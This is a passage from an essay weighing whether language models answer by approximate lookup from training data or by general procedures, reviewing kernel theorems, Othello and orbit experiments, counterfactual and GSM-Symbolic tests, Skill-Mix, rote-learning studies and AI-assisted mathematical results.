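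Inputs can be similar in this sense without being close together. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a wave, which all count as similar however far apart they are. He therefore thinks path kernels help with the problem of many dimensions. If so, the limit that Bengio and colleagues proved for the Gaussian kernel does not carry over to trained networks, and a counting argument can't rule out a retrieval system that learns its similarity function in training.

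The original proof of the theorem assumed infinitely small training steps, which nobody uses, but later papers cover more realistic training. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) extended the theorem to real steps with a small error, and *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removed the error by using a separate kernel machine for each training step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers the methods developers use, such as Adam, which train on random batches of examples. Its version applies to a network's average output and leaves out some common types of network. Guo, He and Morel describe training as a kind of memory, from which a network retrieves information "through learned similarities".

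But the theorem differs from ordinary lookup in several ways. One, which Domingos himself notes, is that the weights in his formula depend on the new input, whereas a normal kernel machine gives each stored example a fixed weight. Courtois and colleagues call this dependence difficult to interpret. They prefer to say that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is a kernel machine, which is exact but much less striking.

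The kernel is also a product of training. Domingos argues that gradient descent only selects from features that the network's design already provides, so he doubts that networks discover new representations. But Guo and colleagues point out that a real network's kernel changes a great deal as it learns, and that trained networks clearly outperform kernel machines whose kernel stays fixed at its random starting state. The similarity function improves during training, which is what people usually mean by learning a representation.

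A language model doesn't carry out the sum either. To do so, it would need the gradient for every training example at every step of training, and each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. A deployed model has only the final parameters. Domingos sees this as an advantage, because the storage doesn't grow with the number of examples. The formula therefore gives the same answers as the model through completely different steps, much as a lookup table could match the answers of a good accountant.

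A model with a single parameter *w* shows this. Given a number *x*, it answers *w* × *x*, and *w* starts at zero. Training it on the twelves column of the multiplication chart, from 1 → 12 to 12 → 144, moves *w* to 12, and the model then gives the right answer for every number, including 13 and a million. According to the theorem, this model is a kernel machine that compares each new number with the twelve stored ones. For a model this simple, the kernel is the product of the two numbers, so a million counts as more "similar" to 12 than 12 does to itself. We can describe the model as retrieving its answer from twelve stored cases or as multiplying by 12. Both descriptions are true and give the same predictions.

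A theorem that holds for every model trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned exactly the right rule, can't show whether a particular model has learned a rule. Yetman and Domingos face the same problem, though they approach it from opposite positions. If any learned similarity function counts as a representation, the retrieval view is never an alternative to representation. Everything a network learns is retrieval, on the other hand, if any sum over training examples counts as retrieval.

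### A version that could be false

The retrieval view becomes testable again if its defenders say in advance what the similarity function and the combination rule can do. The similarity function might be allowed to group prompts by wording, topic or general form, but not by anything that requires solving the problem first. The combination rule might be allowed to copy, vote or average, but not to carry out a procedure of many steps. The translation program and infini-gram satisfy both limits, but a system that sorts the light-switch prompts into odd and even does not.

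It also matters whether the stored cases are whole answers or single steps. The reader of Levesque's Book B looks up every digit but is still doing addition. Similarly, a reasoning model that writes out its work could take each step from a familiar pattern while the sequence as a whole is new. Few defenders of the retrieval view would be satisfied with that, because it would concede that the model works out its answers. The more interesting claim is that models retrieve whole answers, or at least large parts of them. A long written chain of reasoning doesn't prove that a model isn't retrieving. *Molecular Déjà Vu* found that on the collections models commonly recalled, they generally reproduced more of the stored values when they wrote more reasoning first.

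With these limits, approximate lookup implies different results from a general procedure, most clearly when test problems differ from the training examples. If a model answers from similar cases, its accuracy should fall as the nearest training example becomes less similar, even if the problem is no harder. If it uses a general procedure, its accuracy should instead fall as the number of steps grows, and renaming the objects in the problem should make little difference.

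The two accounts also predict different mistakes. When a retrieval system goes wrong, it should tend to give the right answer to some other question, like a student who has memorized last year's exam. In the light-switch problem, it would give the answer to a prompt in which one person acted differently. A system that loses track of a procedure should make errors that depend on where in the procedure it went wrong, whether or not the problem closely resembles a well-known one.

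Finally, the effect of removing training examples should depend on how the model produces an answer. If the answer depends on a handful of similar cases, a model trained without them should lose that answer but keep most of its others. If it comes from a general method, thousands of examples will each have contributed a little, so removing any handful of them should make little difference.

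## Experiments that test for approximate lookup

If a model uses approximate lookup, its accuracy should fall as questions become less similar to its stored cases, even if they get no harder. A test has to vary the similarity while keeping the difficulty the same, but there is no agreed measure of difficulty. The simplest way to control the similarity is to train a model from scratch and leave some examples out of its training data.

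### Leaving out part of the data

The Othello experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite was of this kind. In *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), the training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Leaving out the games that began with the move C5 raised the network's rate of illegal moves only from 0.01% to 0.02%. An untrained network's rate was 93%. According to Yetman, the test games were a standard set, so about a quarter of them would begin with C5. Even if every error came from those games, the error rate on them would be 0.08%.

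A defender of the retrieval view can answer that the missing games were not far from the training games. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may have included some of the test positions. Othello's starting position is also symmetrical, so every game that opens with C5 is a rotated or mirrored copy of a game with another opening. But the network receives only the moves, without information about which squares are next to each other. To match a new game with an old one that reached the same board, it would have to determine that two different lists of moves lead to the same position. Finding a legal move requires mostly the same computation, so if a similarity function could do it, the lookup would add little.

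The network seems to keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. Its lowest error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% when it used the activity of an untrained network. They also altered the first network's activity so that one piece appeared to have changed colour, and found evidence that this affected which moves the network predicted.

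Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, with part of its data missing. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, instead described an unfamiliar world in the prompt. They gave GPT-3 the names of 63 colours, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Most of the colours came from one part of the colour space, such as shades of red, and the model had to name colours from other parts. In another version, they rotated the whole space, so that "red" went with the numbers for some other colour but the relations between colours stayed the same. A memorized colour chart would not help with this version. Finally, they assigned the names at random, which also destroyed the relations between colours.

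They ran similar tests with compass directions and with words such as "left" and "top", using small grids of zeros with a single 1 to mark a position. The table shows how often one of GPT-3's three answers was right.

| What GPT-3 had to name | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Spatial terms | 64% | 65% | 21% |

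The colour result is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the correct name, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", although Yetman writes that an answer had to match exactly. The prompt also always included six basic colours. A program that copied the name of the nearest colour in the prompt could therefore do fairly well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one. That program would be using approximate lookup, with the prompt as its store. However, Patel and Pavlick report that requiring an exact match lowered the scores without changing the pattern, which counts against this explanation.

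The results for compass directions are more convincing. The prompt gave GPT-3 examples of directions such as north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 had to name others, such as south, west and southwest, so it had no correct name to copy. It could have ruled out the names in the examples, but that would have worked just as well with random labels, where it scored only 9%. It probably retrieved the fact that south is the opposite of north, but it then had to apply that fact to a grid in which "north" might point east.

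### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model can do well on new cases without having learned the rule that produced them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the movements of planets in new solar systems with an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

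The simulation used Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of the correct forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. The search produced five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula used the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance.

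For comparison, a much simpler program received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its store. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison matters more for the debate about lookup than Vafa and colleagues' main result does. The simple program was an approximate lookup system, and its predictions obeyed Newton's law because it compared cases by the right quantities. So predictions that follow the correct law don't prove that a model calculates with it. The transformer's failure shows only that it had not learned to compare solar systems the way Newton's law requires.

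*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, nothing in the model marked neighbouring bins as closer together than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise to the training examples. Their transformer then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited the model to the planet's most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

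Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure that works for any planet in a simple orbit, although it doesn't explain why the planet moves that way. So a model that fails to learn Newton's law isn't necessarily a lookup system.

Vafa and colleagues also found limits to what networks learn from Othello. Several kinds of network chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when trained on new tasks that depended on the board, they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to choose a move. That knowledge still helped with another task. After further training, a transformer already trained on Othello could tell which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

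A small test of commercial models in 2025 also gave poor results. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models, but they failed to recognize that it applied.

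### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. They asked about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and about programs in a version of Python that numbers items from one instead of zero. They also asked for sums in number systems other than base 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, for example, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The method is the same as in school arithmetic, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

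GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the instructions by asking easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and GPT-4 usually passed. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it for most bases.

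All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Their accuracy therefore depended on how common a base is rather than on its closeness to 10. We would expect this if the models had memorized sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 10, few enough for any of these models to store all the answers.

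But practice could produce the same pattern. People who know how to add in any base also make more mistakes in one they rarely use, especially if they have to answer quickly. Wu and colleagues admit that the changed tasks may have been harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 are longer on average. The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task usually did well on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

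Tests of grammar gave similarly mixed results. Chang and Bergen surveyed more than 250 studies of models from this period and report that the models generally matched a verb to its subject even when other nouns came between them. But the models were less accurate on rare or complex sentences, and their accuracy depended on the particular nouns and verbs.

A better-known test, GSM-Symbolic, keeps the rules of a problem but changes its details. Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced it in 2024, turning problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic word problems, into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. They also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis for three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than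 average. Some models subtracted the five, as if answering a more familiar kind of question.

Later work has weakened the main result. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) compared 20 open-weight models on the old and new problems, using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise, so the new problems may have been harder as well as less familiar. The eight models also had different weaknesses, such as doing the arithmetic or keeping track of what each number stood for.

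Small models can still lose accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, but their training makes a large difference. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% without extra training, 70.7% after training on worked solutions and 79.6% after training focused on the logical relations within a problem. Gains this large would be unexpected if the scores measured a fixed inability to reason.

### Easy questions and current models

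Models in 2026 make few mistakes on questions like these, so researchers have to look harder for failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family share the same logic but differ in their names, wording or picture. The table gives each model's average score on a single try and its chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each.

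| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. A drop of this kind follows from arithmetic, so it is not by itself evidence of the fragility that approximate lookup predicts. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and each try is independent, it will get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did better than that because they tended to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly.

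The pattern of failures within a family is more informative. If a model lacked a stored case for a kind of problem, it should tend to fail several versions of that problem. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. So the model rarely lacked the whole skill.

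However, different models tended to fail on the same version. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. Models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but got the other three wrong in only 11 of 324. That version may have resembled a misleading text that all the models had seen in training, or it may have been harder in a way that the people who checked the questions didn't notice.

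Kelly and colleagues had another language model sort the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of them, the model being tested had either given the standard answer to a well-known puzzle without noticing a changed detail or accepted a false premise. Approximate lookup predicts this kind of mistake. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and many others were off by one or had a single wrong element. Miscounting mugs, for example, probably doesn't come from recalling the answer to another question.

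These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They may also overstate the share of retrieval errors, because the researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media, where altered riddles are popular.

Reasoning before answering helped much more with arithmetic and symbols than with pictures. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right in 97.5% of the families that involved arithmetic or symbols. With low effort, this fell to 55.1%. On questions about pictures, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model that copied complete answers to arithmetic puzzles would gain little from the extra steps. The evidence isn't conclusive, since *Molecular Déjà Vu* found that more reasoning can also help a model recall stored values.

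### New combinations of familiar skills

Skill-Mix, which Yu, Kaur and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether models can write texts that probably don't already exist. It combines several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, with a topic such as sewing. The model has to write a few sentences on the topic that demonstrate all the skills.

With 100 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. A training text of 15 trillion tokens has room for 300 billion passages of 50 tokens each, so the number of combinations alone doesn't show that a particular one is absent from the training text.

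The rarity of the skills matters more. Suppose that each skill appears in one passage in a hundred and the topic in one passage in a thousand, independently of one another. A particular combination of five skills and a topic would appear in about one passage in 10<sup>13</sup>, and the chance of finding it among 300 billion passages would be about 3%. Yu, Kaur and colleagues made a similar calculation and concluded that GPT-4, which did reasonably well with five skills, was probably combining them in ways that did not appear in its training data.

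This is good evidence against copying whole passages, but skills don't really occur independently, since a writer who uses one rhetorical device is more likely to use another. A model could also retrieve a sentence that shows two of the skills and attach another that shows the rest, though it would still have to make the sentences fit together and suit the topic. GPT-4 was also one of the graders, so the scores depend partly on its own judgement.

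Other researchers have measured how much of a model's writing is new by searching its training text for the same sequences of words. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2021 for GPT-2 and several smaller models. The models' individual phrases were less original than those in human writing, but their overall sentence structure was at least as original. The models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues studied a newer family of models called Pythia. They found that sequences of more than four tokens were new less often in the models' text than in human writing, while shorter sequences were new more often.

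These measurements confirm that models write new sentences and sometimes copy old ones. They can't show where the content came from, because a search for matching words misses paraphrases. If a model restated a memorized argument in new words, the search would count the whole text as new.

### New questions about memorized facts

A model can answer from memory even when the question is new to it. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) showed how, using invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross.

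1. They trained a model to repeat each pair of names with a meaningless symbol between them, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They used 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as mother or author, and went through them 20 times.
2. They tested the model with ordinary questions about the facts. It answered 36% correctly.
3. They trained it briefly on an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the 100 pairs.
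4. They tested it again, with the other pairs and with wordings it had not seen. Its accuracy rose to 76%.

Further training on a single pair was sometimes enough. After memorizing 100 facts about authors, the model was trained further on only one of them and could then answer 76% of questions in new wordings. It also answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although all the extra training was in English. It did not give the memorized names in response to unrelated questions, so it had learned what the symbol meant and was not just repeating a name whenever it saw the item paired with it.

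More memorization led to better generalization. When the model had made three passes through the author facts before the extra training, it answered 35% of the newly worded questions correctly. After six passes it answered 89% correctly, and after 20 passes it answered 98%.

This experiment is the best evidence here for approximate lookup in a language model. Nobody can work out the name of Gene Finley's mother by reasoning, so the model had to store it. It then learned which questions the stored answer fits, so it generalized to new questions without producing any new answers. For factual questions, a high score on unfamiliar wordings can't rule out retrieval, and we shouldn't expect it to, because people also have to remember such facts.

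The result doesn't extend to questions whose answers the model has never stored. Wu and colleagues linked some of their facts in chains, so that answering where someone's mother studied would require combining two facts. They describe their evidence that memorization helps with such reasoning as preliminary.

### Answers that nobody had found

Open problems in mathematics seem to be a good test of whether a model can do more than retrieve solutions, provided someone has established that nobody has already solved them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published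 papers, and Weil deleted the announcement.

Finding those papers was useful because specialists had overlooked them. But the episode supported the sceptics who doubt that language models reason. The model had retrieved whole answers, and informed people briefly mistook them for discoveries.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives many such pairs. For example, if neighbouring grid points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of one. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in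 one direction and four in the other. Erdős showed that with larger grids and finer spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any positive number *e*, however small, the number of pairs would stay below *n*<sup>1+*e*</sup> once *n* was large enough.

By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one. To check a counterexample, one calculates the determinant and finds two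 different points that the map sends to the same place, since no map could then return both to where they started.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have come from a brute-force search. If such a simple refutation of a famous conjecture had already been in print, someone would almost certainly have checked and publicized it, so the model probably didn't retrieve it. The papers that GPT-5 found in 2025 could go unnoticed because they dealt with much less prominent problems. Since brute force is unlikely, the model also probably didn't find the counterexample by making random changes to stored examples until one worked.

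A system that found the most similar stored texts and copied their conclusions would also have been more likely to produce another attempted proof than a disproof. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove both conjectures, so the literature contained many partial results in their favour. People found the Jacobian result with the help of a model, so they may have contributed to it, but they couldn't have given the model a finished answer because nobody had one.

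These results therefore rule out the retrieval of whole answers, at least for these two problems, but not the use of stored parts. A new proof usually consists mostly of known techniques, whether a person or a machine writes it, and a model trained on the mathematical literature has seen many of them. A defender of the retrieval view can say that the model recalled each step from similar proofs and that only the order was new.

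That reply doesn't explain how the model chooses its steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and mathematicians know 100 techniques to try at each one. That makes 10<sup>40</sup> possible sequences, far too many to store or to try one by one, and nearly all of them fail. The model might still rely on similarity, preferring steps that worked in comparable situations and abandoning those that fail. A mathematician's intuition may work in much the same way. We can't tell from the published proofs whether the model chose its steps like this or had a more general understanding of the problem, because both could lead to the same proof.
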